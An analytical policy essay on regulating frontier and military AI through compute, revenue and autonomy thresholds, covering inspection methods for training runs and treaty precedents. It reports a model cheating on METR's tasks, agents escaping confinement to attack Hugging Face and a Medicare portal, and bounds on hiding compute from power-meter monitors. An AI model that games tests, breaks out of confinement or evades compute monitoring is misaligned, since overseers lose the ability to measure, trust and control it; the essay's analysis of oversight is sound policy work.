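Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only after Anthropic had released them. A rule based on training compute can apply earlier, because a developer has to choose its chips, data and model size before training starts. The rule also works the same way for an army and a chatbot company, because training a given model takes the same number of operations whoever pays for it.

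### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is

*C* = 6*ND*

where *C* is the number of operations (FLOP), *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust itself.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's 10^26. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model of almost this size.

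For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting 37 billion parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the figure in Rahman's paper. Counting all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model over the EU's threshold.

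Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) also describe a method based on hardware. The simplest version multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. Suppose a developer has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed. Training the 400-billion-parameter model would then take about 104 days. An inspector who knew the chips and the dates could make this estimate without seeing the model or knowing what it was for.

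### Current thresholds and their effects

| Rule | Trigger | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^23 FLOP, for a model that generates language, images or video | Suggests that the model is general-purpose |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk, so the provider must notify the Commission and keep the model safe and secure |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | A basic transparency report for each new model, and incident reports within 15 days |
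| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Also a published safety framework and regular summaries of risk assessments |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in yearly revenue | A safety framework and yearly independent audits, both from 2028 |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the lowest threshold is only an indicator. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model reaches 10^25 or the provider expects it to. California's law similarly covers a developer that has started training and intends to use enough compute to meet its threshold.

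Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that neither California nor New York mandates the independent audits that SB 315 requires. The three laws are otherwise similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

The EU guidelines also suggest how to treat a ministry that further trains its copy of a commercial model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, whoever modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The indicative test is whether the extra training used more than a third of the original compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a ministry adapting it with a modest set of classified documents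 would use far less. The test is easy to apply, but, as Hickey pointed out, a little extra training can convert a model to military use.

### Revenue and spending

California and Illinois reserve the heavier duties for developers above a revenue threshold of $500 million, which spares universities and small firms. But a government laboratory is publicly funded and has no revenue in the ordinary sense, so it could train the largest model in the world and still fall below the threshold.

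In California, such a laboratory would at most have the lighter duties triggered by compute alone. In Illinois, it may have no duties at all. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded the signed law, defines a developer as a "person" and lists only private individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies as persons. A state laboratory therefore seems to fall outside the law regardless of its income.

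The revenue test can also miss a private company. A start-up that had raised $5 billion from investors but had nothing to sell yet would have only the lighter duties, unless its affiliates had enough revenue.

Spending is a better measure of a state laboratory's resources because a ministry does spend money, although its budget may be secret and it may already own the chips. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would cover a model trained with more than 10^26 operations or with compute that cost over $100 million. A fixed sum buys more computing as prices fall, so the spending threshold alone would exempt larger and larger training runs.

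### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for some ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / *g*^*t* after *t* years. It reaches 10^25 when

*t* = ln 10 / ln *g*

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a tenfold reduction takes about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold each year, the same reduction takes about 1.3 years. These rates are assumptions, and the real rate probably differs between abilities. But even at the slower rate, a model just large enough to be covered by California's law in 2026 would have an equally able successor below the EU's threshold before the end of 2028.

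The leading models may already be smaller than legislators expected. Rahman cites Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025 was below the threshold California enacted the following month.

The number of models above each threshold is also growing, because developers are spending more on training. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass Europe's 10^25 threshold within months.

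Legislators who want to cover only the leading developers should raise the threshold as the frontier moves, but those who want to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should lower it as training becomes more efficient. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the EU's threshold raised to spare local firms. The Commission can change it without new legislation but hadn't committed to doing so by April 2026.

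California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change them. Under the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the department must consider whether developers can know in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can check this. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendation.

### Abilities that the count misses

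**Reinforcement learning** trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task. California and Illinois count this compute, but applying 6*ND* to the original training data leaves it out. Generating each attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes about six. For the 400-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning with 20 trillion tokens would add 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and bring the total to 10^26. A regulator therefore needs the developer's records of all its training.

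**Reasoning at run time** adds ability without any training. GPT-5.5 solved another of AISI's long cyber tasks once the testers let it run for longer. For the 400-billion-parameter model, writing a million tokens of reasoning takes about 8 × 10^17 operations, or one 45-millionth of its training compute. A user could make it reason ten times longer about every problem without changing its classification under a training threshold.

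**Distillation** passes on ability with less compute than training from scratch. Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens written by a 400-billion-parameter model. Training the smaller model takes 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of what the larger one took. The smaller model won't have all the larger one's abilities, but it might have a dangerous one. SB 53 adds up the compute for a model's original training and later modifications, but doesn't mention the compute behind a separate model that wrote the training data.

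**Specialised biological models** can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. The Biden administration's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, but this lapsed with the order. California and Illinois have no equivalent. Their laws cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so they would not cover a model trained only on viral genomes, even if training it took 10^27 FLOP.

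Small military models fall even further below any threshold. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, report that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters on cheap onboard computers. They also describe a Chinese-made dataset for training a model to find the radar and missile parts of US and allied destroyers. They argue that regulators favor compute as a measure because chips are easy to count, but that it is a poor guide to whether someone can use a model as a weapon.

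That is a strong argument against using compute to govern weapons. It is weaker against a frontier rule, which is meant for general-purpose models that might help cause mass harm, not for a drone's object detector. Gupta and Reddie would rather test for dangerous abilities directly. But a regulator can't test a model until it exists, and it can use a compute threshold to identify which developers to visit before then. The two work well together if exceeding the threshold leads to a test and the regulator can also test smaller models when it has a reason to.

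### A training run as an industrial event

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a very large training run is hard to hide, whoever orders it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls it "a reasonably visible industrial event", because it needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before the model is finished. Rahman thinks that a frontier-scale data centre is too large and uses too much power to conceal. A defence ministry's data centre needs electricity and cooling just as a company's does.

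Smaller sites are harder to find. Rahman warns that a developer could spread a training run over many of them, each too small for its heat or electricity use to reveal it. He estimates that passing California's threshold this way would take about $3.8 billion of hardware. A determined state could afford that, so he recommends registering clusters, tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers. The control regime in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) depends on gathering chips into monitored facilities.

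Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published false-alarm rates for this method. Confirming that a training run stayed below a threshold requires better access.

### What the monitors would learn

Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China to show what such access might involve. Each country would have to declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it began. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if it found discrepancies.

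The agreement would give each side a warning without limiting how powerful a model could be. Daley thinks both sides might want the warning if neither expects a small lead to last. A state that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

Under a threshold based on the size of training runs, monitors would have to check only how large a run was, not whether it was civilian or military. But one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysts and military programmes. To check the size of a run, monitors might want to know how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what crosses the network and what the training job is. They could then work out how fast the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Checking a run's size could therefore expose the same secrets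 that make its purpose hard to establish.

Even a narrow report can reveal more than the parties intended. A series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. Daley adds that a state has to worry about what a rival's future AI could infer from data the state hands over today.

Daley therefore proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see isn't enough. He concedes that it is "conjecture" whether anyone could achieve this against a hostile state.

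Without it, he expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to limit access, the limits leave more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. In the 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections. A future AI treaty could leave out military clusters for the same reason.

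### Evidence from a power meter

Two technical studies suggest how large the drawbacks of filterability might be. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined the least intrusive monitoring, a trusted meter on the power supply. Its readings reveal nothing directly about the model or the data, but they don't reveal the number of operations either, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the average energy per operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule.

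They calculated *β*, the largest amount of hidden computing that the meter can't rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the same time. If *h* is the fraction of capacity that the declared work uses, their measurements give roughly

*β* = the smaller of 2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*)

The first expression is the hidden work that the energy reading allows. It grows with the declared work because the inspector doesn't know exactly how much energy that work should take. The second is the hidden work that would fit into the machine's spare time. The two are equal when *h* is about 0.42, where *β* is 1.16. *β* can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast.

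This is a cautious upper limit, since a single schedule may not be able to give a cheater every advantage at once. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid 0.41. If the inspector could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 0.059 in the most favourable case.

If these fractions held for a cluster able to do 10^26 operations in the monitored period, the inspector couldn't use the meter alone to rule out a hidden run of 1.16 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold. Adding re-running would reduce the largest possible hidden run to 5.9 × 10^24, below even the EU's threshold. But the fractions come from measurements of individual chips of an older type and assume that the declared work really took place, so a real cluster could give quite different results.

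The improvement also has the drawback Daley describes. An inspector would need access to the work to re-run it, and an army would be reluctant to give a rival's inspector its training data or the questions its analysts had asked.

### Checking work without reading it

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to keep the work hidden from the inspector. Devices on every cable between the cluster and the outside world would compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

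Later, the inspector could pick some hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a separate secure facility. The facility would check the data against the declared work without showing the data to the inspector. The inspector would need to check only a sample. If the operator had misreported one record in 1,000, a random sample of 3,200 would include at least one false record about 96% of the time.

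The operator could also monitor the line that carries the hashes to make sure nothing else reaches the inspector. This is close to what Daley asks for. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that such tools could make agreements credible without exposing secrets.

But Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device they designed. It is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the cluster unnoticed, but it doesn't directly prevent the work. Somebody would still have to guard the building against hidden transmitters, and the design doesn't address an undeclared second data centre. An army would also have to trust the secure facility with its data. It may find that easier than trusting a foreign inspector, but it could reasonably refuse to do either.

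A treaty needs a rule for cases where monitors can't get enough assurance that chips aren't doing prohibited work. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires those chips to be switched off and kept off under inspection. That gives operators a strong reason to cooperate, but few armed forces would agree to it for a cluster they rely on in a war.

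The secrecy problem is smaller under a national law because the regulator can use its own inspectors with security clearances. It can also check companies' reported compute against their chip purchases and electricity bills.

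## Drawing the line at autonomy

Autonomy is how far a system acts toward a goal without a person deciding or approving each step. Whoever runs a finished model can change its autonomy in an afternoon, unlike its training compute, which is fixed. Autonomy is still an attractive trigger for rules on accidents like those of 2026, because an agent that acts by itself can do damage in a hospital as well as in an army.

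### The model and everything around it

Suppose a company licenses the same model to three customers. An insurance firm's staff ask it questions in a chat window. A university lets it edit files and run programs, but a person approves each command. An army supply office gives it the passwords to an ordering system and leaves it running overnight. The three copies are identical, but only the army's can order 10,000 tyres without a person approving the order.

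Autonomy is a property of a deployed system, which includes the model, its tools, its permissions and the people supervising it. Testing only the model shows what it can do by itself, but not what it is allowed to do once deployed. The developer may not know that either, since the customer sets up the tools, permissions and supervision. A rule based on autonomy therefore needs to give duties to whoever deploys the system as well as whoever trained the model.

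Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a scale based on the role that the agent's design leaves to its user:

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs everything and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent share the planning and the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
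| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and turns to the user for risky steps or when it is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | The user can only watch and, if necessary, switch the agent off |

The university's agent is in the lower half of this scale, and the army's is at level 5. Feng and colleagues suggest that outside bodies could certify the highest level at which an agent may run, given its abilities and surroundings. But the scale describes an agent's design. If the user of a level 4 agent approves everything without reading it, the agent is in practice running at level 5.

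### Ability and permission

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. A naval mine has almost no abilities, but once it is in the water, it can explode without anyone's approval. A frontier model in a chat window might be able to do days of programming alone, yet have permission only to answer questions.

If a rule depends on permission, a deployer can easily comply by taking away a password or adding an approval step, but limits on permission work only if the barriers enforcing them hold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't supposed to reach the internet. A rule that depends on ability covers those agents however tightly somebody meant to confine them, but it also covers the insurance firm's chat window. A drafter could use ability to decide which models need testing and secure isolation, and permission to decide which deployments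 need supervision.

In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, sorts AI systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality (the range of tasks they can do) and intelligence (how well they do them). Under his scheme, no special duties apply to a system that is weak in all three, and a system that is strong in only one may need approval for some uses.

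Developers would have to register a system strong in two of the three properties before training it. Before deploying it, they would need independent audits and a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk stays below a set level). For a system strong in all three, a regulator would also have to approve the safety plan before training began. Aguirre would prohibit any model exceeding 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 operations per second in use until countries agree to lift the limit.

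The combination avoids treating a robot vacuum cleaner like a frontier agent, but still covers a very capable chatbot with no autonomy, which is strong in the other two properties. The timing of approval is a harder problem. Approval comes before training but depends partly on autonomy, which customers can add afterwards, so a developer could register its model as a chatbot and let someone else turn it into an agent. To prevent this, the regulator would have to judge how autonomous the model could become with good tools. It would also have to define "strong", which is at least as difficult as defining "meaningful" help with a weapon.

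### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of a model's ability to work alone is METR's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and works out the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading the time horizon as how long the agent can keep running, since an agent may finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes.

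METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the chance of success is roughly

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. Suppose *h* is 11.3 hours and *b* is 1. The model would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 2.8 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. If the curve held for longer tasks, the model would still succeed a tenth of the time on tasks of about 102 hours. An office that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the seven-minute figure, while a regulator worried about an attacker who can keep trying needs the 102-hour one. The 50% horizon is convenient for comparing models, but a legal trigger could reasonably use another point on the curve.

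With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR couldn't settle on a horizon at all. The model often broke the rules of a task or exploited a loophole in it, and METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. R&D World gives the results under three ways of scoring those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
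| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

The interval for the middle estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years, partly because leaving out the cheating removed the data for several of the longest tasks. The 270-hour figure is well beyond the range in which the tests are reliable. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

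If a law set its trigger at 40 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule and covered under the other two. The usual rule makes sense for a buyer who wants the work done properly. A regulator has reason to worry about it, because an agent that cheats on a test may be more dangerous than one that fails. But counting every trick as a success isn't right either, because tricking a scoring program doesn't prove that the agent could have done 270 hours of work without cheating. It would be better to report the cheating rate separately and let a high rate trigger closer supervision by itself.

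A horizon is also limited as evidence because it covers only software tasks and depends on the tools METR gives the model. An army with better tools might get more out of the same weights. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had received sensitive information. A regulator would need the right to publish a result that the developer disliked.

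### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has used autonomy as a boundary since 2012. Under the original definition, which Gubrud (2015) discusses, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on. It is semi-autonomous if a person has selected the target or group of targets. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps this basic division.

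According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, the directive does not ban any type of weapon, although many people think it bans autonomous ones. It only determines which weapons need extra review. Senior officials must review those weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. DoD ManTech's account of the 2023 changes says the general standard is that the people in charge of a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. This standard is looser than requiring a person to approve every strike.

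Gubrud objected that the 2012 version let a weapon avoid the review if the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous, even if its purpose was to kill people. The 2023 version exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which it is designed to work autonomously. This is an improvement, because a weapon may take only a second to switch modes. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* notes that many existing weapons fit several of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on the mode. But Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that some reviews can still be waived and that key terms remain ambiguous.

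The 2023 text of the directive may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, so anyone borrowing the directive's wording should look for a newer version.

American targeting doctrine is also changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a person initiates actions, and anticipated future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That change would move the person towards the observer's role on Feng and colleagues' scale. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.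 Both statements could be true, since the Pentagon's reply concerns the present and the doctrine's prediction concerns the future, but they describe different roles for the human.

A rule that relies on monitoring can also fail because nobody was hired to do it. The Government Accountability Office asked officials on ten military AI projects about the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common this is, and some were at an early stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office that helps teach staff those guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

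Congress could replace internal policy with law. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Senate Democrats then blocked their chamber's version of the bill in July in protest over the war with Iran, and War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports no progress on it since.

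### The UN talks and the statement on nuclear weapons

According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries at the Geneva conference wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The conference extended the talks by two years. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that government experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument. But in March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still found no agreed definition of these weapons in international forums.

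The Red Cross wants to go beyond a single test of autonomy. According to A News, it would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrict the rest. This division makes sense because a gun that shoots down incoming shells may have to fire before anyone could approve the shot, and it isn't aiming at a person. A full ban on acting without approval would make that gun useless and leave the people it protects less safe.

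The United States and China have agreed on a much narrower limit. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their affirmation was a political statement with no definitions, inspections or penalties. But because it concerns a single decision, the two governments didn't have to agree on what counts as AI or reveal anything about their other systems.

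The wording leaves out everything that happens before the decision. A president could decide personally based on a false warning from one model and a list of options from another, and both governments could still say a human had remained in control. American policy was already broader in 2022, when the Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

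### The 99% autonomous weapon

Any rule on "full" autonomy has a similar gap. Suppose software watches a city, identifies people, ranks them as targets, chooses a weapon and picks the moment to fire, and then an officer presses a button. The system has done almost all of the work, but it isn't fully autonomous. The limit on fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic wanted in its Pentagon contract would have had the same gap unless the contract defined "fully autonomous" carefully.

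*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would treat software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Simmons-Edler and colleagues base a behavioural definition on their test of whether AI contributes to a decision to use lethal force. They would require extra oversight of a military system, whether or not a person supervises it, if it meets three conditions: it passes the test with some degree of autonomy, it needs AI methods such as neural networks to work, and those methods bring risks such as misidentifying targets or escalating unpredictably.

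This definition covers the officer with the button but leaves out weapons that have been autonomous for decades without posing these risks. Critics of the American definition complain that it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s that seeks out radars, needs no human to pick its target, but it follows simple rules and behaves predictably. At the other extreme, one influential definition requires a system to expand its abilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that such thresholds exclude most systems in use today.

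Their definition is still vague, because "contributes" could include an AI weather forecast that a commander reads before an air strike. It also depends partly on a system's purpose, so an inspector has to know that the system's output is used in lethal decisions, which an army is most likely to hide. The definition suits a rule on weapons better than one on frontier AI, because it would miss an agent that breaks into a foreign power company without being told to, which has nothing to do with lethal targeting.

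### Using autonomy as a trigger

A frontier AI rule based on autonomy works best against accidents. It would cover both the agent that broke into the Medicare portal and an army's spare-parts agent that did the same, with no need to decide which was civilian. The useful duties are also much the same for both: keeping the agent's permissions narrow, recording what it does, and making sure somebody can stop it.

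An autonomy trigger works badly against misuse. A chatbot that answers a terrorist's questions about growing a virus takes no action, and the terrorist decides every step. A model that advises a general in a nuclear crisis also leaves the decisions to a person. The trigger would miss both, however dangerous the advice. A rule that required full autonomy would not cover even the 2025 espionage campaign, in which Claude did 80–90% of the work. These cases need a capability trigger that applies whether or not the model can act.

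Deployers can also satisfy an autonomy rule on paper by having a person approve every action. Someone who approves 1,000 actions in an eight-hour shift without breaks has about 29 seconds for each. That may be enough time to review a file move, but far too little to check a target.

A regulator can test whether human approval is a real check on the agent. It could use the system's records to see how long people take to decide and how often they refuse. A low refusal rate proves little, since the agent may rarely propose wrong actions, so an inspector could add some wrong actions to the queue in a safe test. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays. An approver who stops 18 of 20 wrong actions is supervising the agent, but if he stops only two, the regulator should treat the system as one that acts alone.

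## What to do about military developers and users

Drafters who use capability, compute or autonomy as a rule's trigger still have to decide whether the rule binds armed forces. A finding that a defence ministry's model is dangerous has no effect if the law doesn't apply to the ministry. Drafters have five main options and can combine some of them.

| Option | Coverage | Main cost | Incentive to relabel civilian work as military | Sign of failure |
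|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude armed forces | Civilian models and uses only | Nobody outside learns of military accidents | High if one defence contract exempts a whole model | Companies move frontier training under defence contracts |
| Cover development, exempt military use | Every model until an army starts using it | Armies wait for test results | Low for companies; ministries may call further training "use" | Military copies change a lot without a new test |
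| Same duties, cleared national assessors | Every model, throughout | Few people have both the skills and the clearance | Low unless cleared assessors are more lenient | Assessors never object, or test only after deployment |
| Declared exemptions under conditions | Everything except what a state declares | Declarations reveal something about military programmes | Moderate, because each exemption is on record | Exemptions multiply and never end |
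| Separate military agreement | Military models, once states agree | Years without any rule | High until the agreement exists | Deadlines pass, or the text has no checks |

States have already tried versions of three of these options, in treaties on aircraft, chemical weapons and nuclear material.

### Excluding armed forces

The Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs international civil aviation, doesn't apply to "state aircraft". Under Article 3, these include any aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" (United Nations Treaty Series, 1948). ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994) concludes that use decides an aircraft's status, and that its owner, registration and markings matter only as evidence of use. The same airliner can therefore change from a civil aircraft to a state aircraft when its use changes.

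The convention gives little guidance on when a flight counts as military use, and by 1994 no ICAO body had interpreted the clause. A crew might set off on what it thought was a civil flight, and the country below might treat the plane as a state aircraft flying without permission. The international airline pilots' association raised this problem at three assemblies.

Defining military aircraft by their technical features had already failed. After the First World War, the Allies wanted to ban German military aviation but not civil aviation, and asked a committee of experts for rules to separate the two. The committee replied that this was impossible, but when the Allies insisted, it produced the Nine Rules of 1922, which used criteria such as engine size, speed and load. Many civil aircraft soon met the criteria too, and the rules didn't last. A definition of "military model" based on size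 or speed would probably not last either.

Another part of Article 3 of the Chicago Convention would be worth copying. It requires states to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they make rules for their own planes, including military planes, which the convention generally excludes. A frontier AI rule that excluded armies could similarly require them to keep their AI agents off civilian networks and to warn a network's owner if an agent got in.

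Article 3 also requires a state aircraft to get permission to fly over another country, which gives its operator a reason to pass it off as civil. According to the ICAO study, people worried much more about this than about civil aircraft being passed off as state aircraft. A simple military exclusion for AI creates the opposite incentive, because the military label removes duties without adding any restrictions.

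Suppose the civilian duties cost a company $30 million per model, and a defence ministry offers it a $1 million research contract. If the contract makes the whole model military, signing it saves the company $30 million. The company saves nothing if only the ministry's copy counts as military, because it must still meet the civilian duties for the model it sells to everyone else. A drafter could also make the military label less attractive by requiring any model that had used the exclusion to pass the civilian tests before it could be sold to civilians.

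### Covering development and exempting military use

A general-purpose model raises the fewest military secrecy concerns before an army starts using it. A rule can therefore apply in full during training and testing, then exempt a defense ministry's copy once the ministry starts using it. The army gets a tested model without having to reveal what it asks the model. The EU's AI Act seems to work roughly like this for companies that sell to both civilian and military customers.

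Deciding when development ends is harder. The White House memorandum NSPM-11, the current US policy on AI for national security, tells agencies to adapt commercial models, but lets them customise models or build their own when a commercial product doesn't meet their needs. If the law treats further training on classified data as use, a ministry can substantially change a tested model without having it tested again. If that training counts as development, the resulting classified model has to be tested, so this option still requires some assessors with security clearance.

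The EU's one-third test for modified models would miss most of these changes. A better trigger for retesting would be any further training aimed at a listed dangerous capability, however little compute it uses.

Exempting military use also means that a developer may never learn of a flaw that only an army has noticed. The law could require the ministry to report flaws in the model itself, without any details of the mission. The fix might still be slow to reach the ministry's copy. NSPM-11 calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system the forces rely on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. An army can reasonably want this, but waiting for approval could mean that civilian users such as hospitals get the fix first.

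### The same duties with cleared assessors

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* has no military exclusion. Under Article I of the text published by the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate, each state promises never to develop, hold or use chemical weapons, or make "any military preparations" to use them.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its "types and quantities" fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and military work that doesn't depend on poisoning people. An army can therefore keep a toxic rocket fuel, or a small amount of nerve agent to test its gas masks.

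The phrase about types and quantities lets an inspector check a claim about purpose. A few grams of nerve agent next to a mask laboratory would support the army's explanation that it is testing masks, but several tonnes wouldn't. Inspectors also use the convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, to know what to look for. The definition of a weapon isn't limited to those lists, so it covers a newly invented nerve agent from the start. For the chemicals on Schedule 1, a state may have a "single small-scale facility" for permitted work.

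A frontier AI rule could adopt much of this. It could ban a few purposes for everyone, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and list the capabilities that assessors must test for. Each state could keep its most dangerous military models at one declared, secure site. The quantity test is harder to adopt, because an army with one copy of a model can make a thousand more in an afternoon. Inspectors might instead measure the computing power available to run the model. A cyber unit testing its own networks needs a closed range and a modest number of chips, not thousands of agents connected to the internet.

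A treaty also needs national laws that apply to the state itself. Canada's chemical weapons act, published by Justice Canada, is "binding on Her Majesty in right of Canada or a province", so the government can't claim that the ban applies only to private citizens. The Illinois bill on frontier AI would need a clause like that to cover a state laboratory.

The United States already has part of the framework for cleared testing. NSPM-11 gave the intelligence and defence agencies 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It also called for a policy on AI in national security systems that is as consistent as possible with the rules for the rest of government. But the officials in charge of the testing methods work for the organisations that want to use the models.

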